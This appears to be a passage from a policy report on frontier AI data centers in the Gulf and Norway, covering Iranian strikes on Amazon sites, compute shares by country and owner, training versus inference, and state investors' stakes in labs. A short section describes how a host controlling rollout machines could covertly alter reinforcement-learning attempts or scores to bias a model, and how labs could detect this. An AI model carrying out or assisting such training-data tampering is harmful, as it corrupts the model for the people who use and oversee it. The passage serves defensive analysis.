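A data center's location also exposes the tenant to the host country's enemies. Iran began firing missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbors after the United States and Israel attacked it on 28 February 2026. Within days, it had directly hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and a drone that landed nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026).

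Cloud companies prepare to lose one building, but not usually two at once. They divide each region into "availability zones", separate data centers that back one another up. Iran's attacks knocked out two of Amazon's three zones in the UAE and impaired one in Bahrain, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Customers who kept their backup in another zone in the same region could lose both copies of a service. The outages affected banking and payments (Kahn 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). Amazon advised customers to restore their systems from backups in other regions, ideally in Europe.

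Amazon first expected recovery to take "at least a day", but The Straits Times reported that its cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

Iran attacked Amazon's sites in Bahrain again, and one attack came a day after its Revolutionary Guards threatened Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. In July, Iranian state media claimed that cruise missiles had "destroyed" an Amazon facility there in response to the American bombing of an unfinished nuclear plant (Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*). Satellite images support the claim of missile damage at two sites, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*, but the word "destroyed" comes from Iranian state media. The Revolutionary Guards said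 they chose the sites because Amazon supports American military operations.

Both of Iran's stated reasons concern the United States, so the company and the host country each expose the other to risk. Amazon was within range because it had built in the Gulf, and missiles landed in Bahrain's towns partly because Bahrain hosted an American cloud company.

The attacks are good evidence about the risks of location. Iran stopped work at the sites without owning, renting or entering them, so a tenant choosing a host country has to consider everyone who could do the same. The attacks provide little evidence about landlords and leases, because these were ordinary cloud data centers that Amazon runs itself.

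In April, Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target and showing a map of the supposed site. Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters (carried by The Straits Times). The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already targeted during the war.

### The redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus

Reuters reported in September, citing people familiar with the project, that it would likely be spread across several sites instead of one campus of about 26 square kilometers. Officials were considering underground halls, drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power. They might put the most sensitive systems, such as those holding military data, inside mountains.

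G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the details. This is compatible with the sources' account, because they expected the first phase to continue with some added protection and the later phases to move. Reuters could not find out how close officials were to a final plan, or what it would cost.

Spreading the campus across several sites would help protect OpenAI against missiles, but not against the Emirati government, which could give the same order at every site. Extra generators have the same limit because the authorities can turn them off, as the fire department did with Amazon's. A lab worried about interference from its host government needs spare capacity in another country.

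Khazna, the G42 company building the campus, said it had seen no slowdown in customers' demand or confidence, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. Winston Ma, an AI investor and New York University professor quoted in the same article, expected Western cloud companies to hedge by redistributing their data centers around the world. He warned that without their long-term commitments, the Gulf projects could become high-tech real estate with no servers. The first phase of the campus is reportedly no longer called Stargate, though OpenAI says it is still making good progress in the UAE.

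The opening date has slipped, but not by much for a building site in a war:

| Date of statement | Source | Expected opening of the first 200 MW |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI | During 2026 |
| December 2025 | Head of Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign investor | Third quarter of 2026 |
| June 2026 | TradeArabia | Before the end of 2026 |
| September 2026 | Khazna | Fourth quarter of 2026 |

The December target comes from The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025), and the June one from TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*.

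It is not clear whether the first 200 MW has opened. Epoch AI still listed no working capacity in late November 2026, and the 1 December opening in its timeline is a projection. OpenAI has a local inference service, but the service's GPUs could be in another Emirati data center.

### Why interrupting is not directing

The bargaining model treats all of a host's demands alike, but in practice some are much easier to enforce than others.

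The UAE can check whether OpenAI has met a demand for higher rent or for 10,000 chips, because it can see whether the money arrives and its engineers can log in and use the chips. If it asked OpenAI to train its next model to be less critical of Gulf rulers, OpenAI could instead add a filter only to the version it serves in the UAE. Emirati officials could test for that by questioning the model from abroad. They would find it much harder to check a demand about which data OpenAI used, which abilities it worked on first, or what it planned for the model after that. OpenAI could also reverse the change once it had enough chips elsewhere.

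An official can shut off the chips or let them run, but training a model involves thousands of smaller decisions, most of which would make no sense to someone outside the lab. A government is unlikely to cut power to a gigawatt data center over the share of Arabic text in a dataset. The host's influence is therefore probably greatest over a few large, visible choices, such as whether OpenAI releases a model in the country or how much computing it reserves for Emirati users.

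To get closer to directing the training, a government would need its own people inside the process, with a right to see the plans and object before a run began. Owning the building or controlling the substation doesn't provide that access or that right. The lab would have to grant them in a contract, or the government would have to require them by law and persuade the lab to stay.

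## Whether frontier models are trained at these sites

A role in the training process would help a host government only if a lab trained its best models in that country. So far, hardly any lab could have done this at the leased sites, because only the small one at Øvrebø, Norway, is known to be running. Whether labs train their best models at these sites will matter more once the larger ones open, because a blackout at a data center used only to run finished models wouldn't delay OpenAI's next model.

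### What the companies say the sites are for

The U.S. Department of Commerce's account of the Abu Dhabi campus describes inference, though it doesn't use the word. It says American cloud companies will use the campus to offer "latency-friendly services" to the nearly half of humanity living within 3,200 km. Latency, the delay between a request and its answer, matters to people using a finished model, but an extra tenth of a second makes no practical difference to an engineer in San Francisco starting a three-month training run.

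Latency is a fairly weak reason to build in the Gulf. Light in optical fiber takes about 32 milliseconds to travel 3,200 km and back, and about 130 milliseconds to travel from Abu Dhabi to Texas and back. Someone waiting several seconds for a written answer wouldn't notice the difference, although it could make a spoken conversation less natural. OpenAI probably wants the campus at least partly for its electricity, which is just as useful for training as for answering users.

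Krishnan's account of Gulf demand, G42's export plans and OpenAI's plans for Britain also point to inference. The plans for Narvik are vaguer. OpenAI mentioned neither training nor inference when it announced Stargate Norway. It said surplus capacity would go to public and private users in Britain, the Nordic countries and Northern Europe, which sounds like an ordinary cloud service. When Nscale announced Microsoft's expansion in April 2026, a Microsoft executive said the expansion would help customers get the infrastructure they needed as European demand grew. Training appears only in the standard company description at the end, alongside fine-tuning and inference.

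None of these statements binds the tenant. No known lease term limits what the tenant may run on the chips, and the newest Nvidia processors can both train models and serve customers. Microsoft could serve customers from Narvik in 2027 and train a model there in 2028 without asking Nscale or the Norwegian government.

Outsiders might not notice if a site switched between inference and training. The cooling equipment visible in satellite images indicates how much heat the chips produce, but not which kind of work they are doing. The local grid company may be better able to tell. In a large training run, thousands of chips start and pause in step, so the site's electricity use can swing sharply within seconds. During inference, electricity use tends to follow users' daily habits. A government that wanted to know whether a lab was training in its country could start by requesting the site's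 power readings.

### Where the largest sites are

Labs seldom say where they trained a particular model. One exception is xAI (now SpaceXAI), which trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 in Memphis, Tennessee. Microsoft also says its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Georgia were built to train frontier models. For most other recent models, the best public evidence is which labs use the largest sites. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's database are all in the United States. The users listed below come from Epoch AI's data, as republished by AIAIAI.FYI.

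| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | Anthropic |
| Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | OpenAI |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 676 MW | 770,000 | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 MW | 769,000 | OpenAI and Microsoft (both likely) |
| *For comparison: Abu Dhabi, first phase* | *200 MW (projected)* | *253,000 (projected)* | *OpenAI* |

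Each of the five has at least three times the computing power projected for Abu Dhabi's first phase. Size matters most for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text and other data. The chips must exchange results at every step, so labs prefer to put as many as possible on one fast network. Inference is easier to divide because a small group of machines can handle a user's request on its own. A lab with sites of different sizes therefore has reason to pretrain on the largest and serve users from the others.

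Abu Dhabi's growth is unlikely to close the gap with the largest US sites. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Stargate UAE should reach its full 1,000 MW around January 2028, but Microsoft's Wisconsin site should have about 2,700 MW by May 2028.

OpenAI also has more than enough inference to fill its foreign sites without moving any training abroad. It had 1.9 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it split its computing that year about evenly between serving users and research and development, which includes training. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. If that means 12 GW and the even split continues,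 OpenAI will need 6 GW to serve its users, six times the planned size of Stargate UAE.

These figures also help estimate how much a lab would lose if a host shut it out. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI put OpenAI's capacity at 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would be 3% to 4% of that, close to the share in the earlier hypothetical example where the host had the weaker position. The full gigawatt would be about 8% of a 12 GW total.

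A lab can sometimes replace that much capacity quickly. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI projects for Abu Dhabi's first phase. But xAI happened to have a finished data center it was willing to give up, and the price may have included a large premium.

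### Accelerators by country

Most new accelerators still go to the United States. Epoch AI's Chip Imports explorer, introduced in October 2026, uses customs records to estimate where they end up. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself, leaving about 18% for all other countries.

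The American share of new computing power has been rising and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Other governments were announcing "sovereign" data centers in the same period. Their countries may have more accelerators than before, since the world total roughly tripled in 2025, but together with China they received a smaller share of the new computing power.

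Computing power depends on the performance of chips as well as their number. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips, 何 reports, but its chips are weaker on average, partly because of export controls. When a minister announces "50,000 accelerators", readers need to know the model to estimate the computing power.

An earlier paper, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), collected data on individual machines and found about 75% of their total performance in the United States and 15% in China. China's share may be lower in the newer data because of the change in method. The earlier paper could count only supercomputers its researchers had found, while customs records cover shipments to unidentified sites.

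Customs records may overstate the number of accelerators in Malaysia, one of the host countries, because some may have been smuggled into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

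Epoch AI's separate data center database is better for studying particular sites than for comparing countries. It covers 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this was 46% of the world's working AI computing power, but the true figure could be from 30% to 79%. To get a better global balance, Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States, so the number of sites listed per country depends partly on this choice. The database may also miss many sites under 100 MW, which together could have a lot of computing power.

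The three sites with the clearest figures are small on a world scale. Epoch AI's numbers for Øvrebø, the first 92 MW at Narvik and the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi add up to about 570,000 H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold around 20 million by the end of 2025. If that total triples again in 2026, the three sites together will have about 1% of it. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that Europe as a whole has about 5% of the world's AI computing.

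#### What the Oxford researchers counted

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), a much-quoted University of Oxford study, gives the impression that AI training is possible in many more places. It divides "compute sovereignty" into levels, including how much AI computing a country has on its territory and the nationality of the companies that own the data centers. The paper's full title adds a third level, accelerators.

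The researchers went through the customer websites of nine leading cloud providers and recorded where each one offered accelerators. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centers. Of these, 132 had accelerators. The 132 were in 33 countries, and 24 of those countries had infrastructure for training. (The Decoder gives the number of countries as 32.)

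The training category comes from an earlier paper by the same researchers, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins. *Compute North vs. Compute South* sorts countries into those whose public clouds have accelerators suitable for developing models, those whose accelerators are more useful for running them, and "Compute Desert" countries with none. A country can therefore be in the training category because a cloud company rents out powerful chips there, even if there are far too few of them to train a frontier model.

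The Oxford count and Epoch AI's estimate differ so much because the Oxford researchers counted regions, while Epoch AI measures computing power. In the Oxford count, a region with 500 suitable chips counts as much as one with 100,000. The count also relies on public price lists, which leave out clusters that one customer rents whole, so it would miss Narvik and Stargate UAE even after they opened. It is useful for finding where a university or start-up can rent a modern accelerator, but not for finding where OpenAI could train its next model.

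### Accelerators by owner and by user

A country's place in the AI industry can depend on its companies or on its land. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates the two across 137 elements of the supply chain. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland hold nine positions, but only one is on Swiss territory. Vietnam has four positions on its land and one held by its companies. Liu and Turobov add that neither connection "alone establishes government control".

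Accelerators are about as concentrated by owner as by country. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. Leaving those out probably explains much of the difference from the 10% located in China, because Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips made up about a third of the country's total.

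American companies run 87 cloud regions with accelerators, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6, according to The Decoder's report on the Oxford study. China's share is about 30% by this count because small and large regions count equally.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns AI chips by taking chip makers' reported sales and assigning them to buyers using company statements, press reports and analysts' estimates. It runs many simulations to estimate the uncertainty in the results. It does not cover where the chips are located, and it counts chips that a lab rents as belonging to the cloud company.

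Leased sites show why ownership is an imperfect measure of control:

| Site | Territory | Likely chip owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narvik | Norway | Nscale (British) | Microsoft, and perhaps OpenAI through it |
| Stargate UAE | UAE | G42 (Emirati) | OpenAI |
| Øvrebø | Norway | CoreWeave (American) | OpenAI (speculative) |
| Abilene | United States | Oracle (American) | OpenAI |

As the Narvik and Abu Dhabi sites add chips, Norway and the UAE will gain share in counts of computing power by location, and Britain and the UAE will gain share in counts by owner. An American company will still decide what the chips compute at both sites. If this kind of lease became common, ownership statistics would give the false impression that control was spreading.

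The closest available measure of who can direct training is therefore who uses the chips. Epoch AI published its first estimates of this in September 2026, covering five labs at the end of 2025:

| Lab | H100-equivalents used | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
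| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The total is about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were working at the time. The rest were used for things such as running other companies' models, recommending videos and choosing advertisements. So a country could have a lot of AI computing that no frontier lab uses. The figures for DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because their parent companies don't publish how they divide their chips.

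All five labs belong to American companies, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A researcher there can direct a training run on Google's machines in Oklahoma, while an engineer at a data center in Norway has no say over what is trained there. Britain may have more influence over frontier models through the people working in London than it would have gained from Stargate UK, though the British government doesn't direct those people either.

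### How much training a site could support

Whatever the tenants intend, a rough calculation shows how large a model someone could train at one of these sites:

training operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of their top speed that the chips sustain in practice. They lose time waiting for data and for one another.

The original plan for Narvik was 100,000 GPUs on 230 MW, or 2.3 kW for each. At that rate, 200 MW would power about 87,000 GPUs. Suppose each performs 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, utilization is 40%, and training lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

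87,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁶ operations

A fifth of the site would manage about 1.4 × 10²⁶.

Two sources support the power figure. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists 20,096 of Nvidia's B200 processors on 42 MW at Øvrebø, or 2.1 kW each. Nellis cites an estimate that a server with 72 of the GB300 processors planned for Abu Dhabi draws about 140 kW, which is 1.9 kW per processor, or 2.2 kW with Epoch AI's allowance for networking and other equipment. This suggests that the 230 MW at Narvik was IT power, because 100,000 of these processors would need about 220 MW before cooling.

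The assumed speed is probably too low, because it is the 16-bit speed of these processors, about half their 8-bit speed, and Epoch AI believes most frontier training now uses 8 bits. The table below therefore uses 8-bit speeds and Epoch AI's estimates of computing power, with the same 40% utilization and 90 days. Reaching 40% utilization may be harder at 8-bit speed. At 30%, every result would be a quarter lower.

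| Chips | H100-equivalents | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Øvrebø | 51,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| One-fifth of Abu Dhabi's first 200 MW (hypothetical) | 51,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| The 35,000 GB300s approved for G42 in November 2025 | 88,000 | 5.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Abu Dhabi's first 200 MW | 253,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Abilene, Texas | 1,019,000 | 6.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,475,000 | 9.1 × 10²⁷ |

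The one-fifth share is hypothetical because nobody has announced a reserved share of Stargate UAE. The chips that the United States approved for G42 are a better guide to how much computing power the UAE could control itself.

These totals are harder to compare with the largest training runs of late 2026, because most labs no longer publish how much computing they use. A common estimate for GPT-4, released in March 2023, is 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The computing used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. If growth continued at that rate from GPT-4, the largest run in December 2026 would take about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. This estimate could be several times too high or too low, since Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025.

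By this estimate, a frontier training run would take about 40 days at Colossus 2 and about 230 days at Abu Dhabi's first phase. OpenAI could train a frontier model in Abu Dhabi, but it would have little reason to wait that long when it could use Abilene instead.

G42's 35,000 processors could perform about a seventh of a frontier training run in 90 days. On the same trend, that amount of computation matches the largest models of mid-2025. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had wanted Emirati companies to get only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. The approval for those 35,000 processors alone would have put G42 roughly at that level, and the July 2026 exemption allows it to import more.

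These numbers overstate what G42 could train, because they assume that one run uses all the chips. A lab first has to test many ideas on smaller models, and Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to such experiments rather than final training runs. If G42 did the same, it would have less than half its chips for the model itself. It would also need chips to serve the model to users afterward. On the other hand, G42 could train for longer than 90 days, start from an open model, or use more efficient training methods. For a country that wants a good model in its own language, even this much computing may be more useful than any influence over OpenAI.

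### Why inference sites still matter

Reinforcement learning uses both training and inference, so the line between them is less clear than the companies' announcements suggest. Some chips run the model to generate attempts at each task, much as they would run it for a paying user. Other chips then adjust the weights, and the first group loads the updated model and starts the next round.

Generating a model's attempts at a task can take more computing than adjusting its weights. The model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and one attempt at a long programming task may last hours. As labs train models to work alone for longer, running the models makes up more of the training.

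The chips that generate attempts and the chips that adjust the weights don't have to be in the same country. During pretraining, chips exchange large amounts of data at every step, so a long distance between them can slow the whole run. In reinforcement learning, a data center in Texas could adjust the weights and periodically send a new version to Abu Dhabi. Sending two terabytes of weights would take 40 seconds over a connection of 400 gigabits per second, and the text of the attempts sent back is usually much smaller. In 2025, the American start-up Prime Intellect trained a model called INTELLECT-2 this way, with contributors around the world generating the attempts. It had 32 billion weights, which is small by frontier standards.

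OpenAI could therefore use the Abu Dhabi site to help train its newest model without building anything new there. A data center that serves users in the Gulf and South Asia is probably less busy while they sleep, and a lab short of chips has a strong reason to use the spare capacity for training.

If machines in the UAE generated attempts for training, they would need a working copy of the model being trained. OpenAI could then no longer protect its newest weights by sending only older models there, and a successful thief would get a much more valuable model.

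The host would gain less from cutting the power. If a site in Abu Dhabi generated a tenth of the attempts, OpenAI could continue with the other nine-tenths, and each round would take about 11% longer. A shutdown would do more harm if most of the attempts came from one country, which is possible if labs use their American sites for pretraining and their foreign sites for everything else.

Someone who controlled the machines could also affect what the model learns in a narrow way, by secretly changing the attempts or the scores, for example so that answers praising a ruler did better. This comes closer to directing the training than anything else a host could do with physical possession. It would be very difficult, because the host would have to get past the protections that guard the weights and make changes subtle enough to escape notice. Prime Intellect expected some of its contributors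 to cheat and built a system to check that their attempts came from the right model. OpenAI could repeat a sample of the work in Texas and compare the results. Tampering would be impractical for a government that wants to keep its tenant, so the danger is mainly a reason for labs to check what comes back from abroad.

Governments that write rules or contracts for these sites should be careful with the phrase "inference only". A US license that let a lab run models in Abu Dhabi but not train them might still let it generate most of the data for its next model there. A tenant generating such data could also truthfully tell its host that it doesn't train models on site. The host would learn more by asking whether the weights of any unreleased model are stored there, and whether any of the chips' output is used for training.

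## Whether investment gives host countries a say

A host government might have a better claim to know what a lab trains at a local data center if it owned part of the lab. State funds from the UAE, Qatar and Singapore have bought shares in American labs, and the UAE has also promised to help pay for data centers in the United States.

### Emirati money in American data centers

As part of its deal for Nvidia's chips, the UAE agreed to invest in the American sites of Stargate, the joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to The Straits Times, which gives no amount or deadline. Krishnan's rule of one new megawatt in the US for each one in the UAE suggests how large the investment might be. The first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi is a $30 billion project, so matching it would cost roughly another $30 billion, though other investors could supply part of the money.

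Abu Dhabi probably wanted to make some of these investments anyway. MGX, its state-backed AI investment company, was one of Stargate's first four equity funders in January 2025, four months before the two governments announced the Abu Dhabi campus.

If MGX owns part of a data center in Texas, it can collect some of the rent, but American officials still control the grid connection, the police and the courts. The investment may even weaken the UAE's bargaining position over data centers on its own soil. Washington could freeze Emirati assets in the United States during a serious dispute, so the UAE would have more to lose from a break. In the earlier bargaining formula, each extra $1 billion of loss for the host lowers the concession it can demand by $500 million. The lab would also lose more from a break if it couldn't replace the Emirati money in its American sites, so the net effect depends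 on how scarce capital is.

### Known stakes in the labs

| Fund | Lab | Known investments |
|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | OpenAI | Joined the October 2024 round; expected in the November 2026 round |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic | Joined the $65 billion round in May 2026 |
| QIA (Qatar) | Anthropic | Joined rounds of $13 billion (September 2025), $30 billion (February 2026) and $65 billion (May 2026) |
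| MGX and QIA | xAI | Both joined the $20 billion round in January 2026 |
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | Joined the September 2025 round, co-led the next two |

The dollar figures are for whole rounds because the funds seldom publish how much they each invested. Zawya lists the three rounds that the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) joined. GIC (2026) announced that it led the February round with the investment firm Coatue, and GIC (2026) names MGX and Temasek, another Singaporean state investor, among the significant investors in May.

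MGX probably owns a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that the fund made $20 billion on paper when Anthropic went public in November. That gain is about 2% of the $965 billion at which investors had valued the company in May.

MGX matters most here because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun, also controls G42, OpenAI's landlord in Abu Dhabi. He could make requests of OpenAI as an investor, as a landlord or as the national security adviser. But MGX also has reasons to behave like an ordinary investor. It owns shares in three competing labs, and *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reports that its AI fund of nearly $50 billion drew on outside investors for the first time. Those investors presumably care more about profit than about a model that suits Abu Dhabi.

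#### OpenAI's November 2026 round

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* that OpenAI was in talks in early October with MGX and the American asset manager BlackRock about raising $30 billion. On 3 November, as OpenAI signed its latest agreements in Abu Dhabi, Lee reported that funds from the region were discussing a funding round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

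Three days later, 钛媒体's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方* relayed a report that an Emirati group including MGX would be the largest investor in OpenAI's new funding round, committing several billion dollars. SoftBank and Coatue were discussing a few hundred million each. OpenAI had cut the round by at least a third and lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, from the $1.5 trillion it had hoped to reach at most in September.

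Investors paid OpenAI the first $11 billion on 6 November and could pay up to $9 billion more, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). The sources didn't name the investors, so it isn't certain that any of the $11 billion came from the UAE.

At that valuation, the entire $20 billion would buy about 1.6% of OpenAI. An Emirati group that supplied half the money would get 0.8%, on top of whatever MGX already owns.

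### Shares, votes, board seats and vetoes

A share in a company usually carries a claim on its profits and a vote, but a company can separate the two. Shareholders vote mainly to choose directors. A board seat gives much more influence than a shareholder's vote, because directors see confidential plans, approve large budgets and can dismiss the chief executive. A veto lets its holder block a particular decision, such as the sale of the company, even if everyone else wants it.

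None of these rights lets an investor choose the data for a training run. A board majority comes closest, because it could replace the people who choose the data.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows how far a lab can separate money from control. It describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | Yes | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
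| N | Business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Limited matters only |

A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic elects four of the company's seven directors, and the general vote elects the other three (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The founders' single Class F share is enough to win that general vote. Together, the founders and employees can overrule the trust (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

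Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, both in Class N shares, and neither company can vote on general matters. Amazon had invested about $8 billion, and Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's stake was worth roughly $74 billion on paper by April.

A state fund with 2% of Anthropic would have even less influence. The filing's cover doesn't show which class of shares MGX or QIA owns. If a fund owned Class N shares, it would have no general vote. If it owned Class A shares, and Amazon and Google held the only Class N shares, its 2% of the company would be 2.8% of Class A and about 1.4% of the general vote, which couldn't decide anything while the founders agreed among themselves.

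OpenAI also separates ownership from control. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that Microsoft owns 27% of the company and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26%, but that only the foundation appoints the board. No Gulf fund is known to have a seat on the board of OpenAI or Anthropic.

American law gives both labs and foreign investors a reason to keep these investments passive. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can review even a small foreign stake in a company with sensitive technology if the investor gets a board seat, confidential technical information or a part in important decisions about the technology. A fund that takes none of these can usually avoid review, which makes it quicker for the lab to raise money and easier for a foreign state to invest.

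### When a lab needs money again

A fund with a small stake can still influence a lab that expects to need more of its money. It has the most influence just before it pays for its shares, when it can ask for a lower price, a data center at home or an early release of a model. Once it has paid, it can't take the money back. It can only sell the shares to someone else, which doesn't stop a training run.

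OpenAI often needs to raise money. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 and was raising more by the autumn. Deutscher cites a report that it had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centers. If the Emirati group's contribution were $5 billion, OpenAI would need ten investors putting in $500 million each to replace it. The group therefore matters far more to the round than a 0.4% stake would suggest.

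Anthropic is in a stronger position. By Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand in October, and Zinner reports that it expected to net about $117 billion from its stock market listing and a concurrent private share sale. Together, these come to almost $250 billion, against $70.7 billion of commitments due in the twelve months after September. In 2025, Amodei had looked to the Middle East because the region had $100 billion or more to invest. Anthropic expected to raise more than $100 billion from the share sales alone.

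Anthropic's needs will grow, though. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company's filing lists $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Zinner puts all its commitments at roughly $900 billion over a much longer period. As a listed company, Anthropic can still sell new shares to anyone. It sold more than 1.1 billion at $83 each in November (Anthropic, 2026), so a refusal from QIA would have made little difference. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, so Gulf funds probably have more influence over it now than they will afterward.

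An investor can also attach conditions to its money. The chip maker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in stages, as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. AMD paid $2.5 billion of this at the listing. Its shares carry no general voting rights, but the agreement gives Anthropic a financial reason to use AMD's hardware.

A state fund could likewise release its money in stages as the lab took more data center capacity in the country. This would give the host more influence over where the lab builds than a few percent of the votes would. Tying the money to training would work less well, because training is harder to check than capacity.

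### Who owns the landlords

Host countries can also own part of the companies that rent out the chips. Norway's Aker is the largest outside shareholder in Nscale, with about 23.9%, according to 证券时报's *英伟达投的AI算力公司，冲刺美股IPO* (2026). Aker has far more say in Nscale than any Gulf fund has in Anthropic. After Nscale's planned listing, each ordinary share will carry one vote, Rijo reports.

Aker may have a veto over some decisions. Nscale hopes to raise up to $3 billion at a valuation of up to $35 billion. If it raised the full amount by selling new shares, Aker's stake would fall to about 22%. Nscale is an English company, and English law requires 75% of the votes cast to change a company's constitution. Aker could block such a change on its own if fewer than about 88% of all votes were cast.

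Aker's investment doesn't give Norway's government a veto. Aker is a listed company whose main owner is the businessman Kjell Inge Røkke, and his interests as a shareholder may differ from those of a Norwegian factory owner waiting for electricity.

Nvidia has power over Nscale despite having no votes. It owns more than 5% of the company, all in non-voting shares that no other investor will have. Nscale also agreed to issue $1 billion of convertible notes or non-voting shares to Nvidia, and $2.1 billion of notes to investors, according to 杨's *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请*. 证券时报 attributes the full $3.1 billion to Nvidia, probably because it combined the two amounts. Nscale has nothing to install at Narvik without Nvidia's processors, so Nvidia can hurt the company more by delaying a shipment than Aker can by voting against a director.

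Microsoft leases data center capacity in Abu Dhabi from G42 and also owns part of the company. The investment came with a board seat for Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who can see and question G42's plans, though Sheikh Tahnoun still controls the company. No Emirati official is known to have the same access to OpenAI.

A country that owns the landlord has the most influence before the landlord signs a lease. The owners can choose managers who will refuse a tenant, reserve some chips for domestic users or insist on a right to inspect the site. After that, they are bound by what the company agreed to. Even with a larger shareholding, Aker couldn't use its votes to change what Microsoft runs at Narvik under the existing contracts.

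### Looking for a case of influence

None of the accounts of MGX's and QIA's investments described here includes a state investor changing what a lab trained or where it built. Most are short business stories about sums and valuations, so the lack of an example is weak evidence that this has never happened. A fund that influenced a lab's decision in private would also have little reason to announce it.

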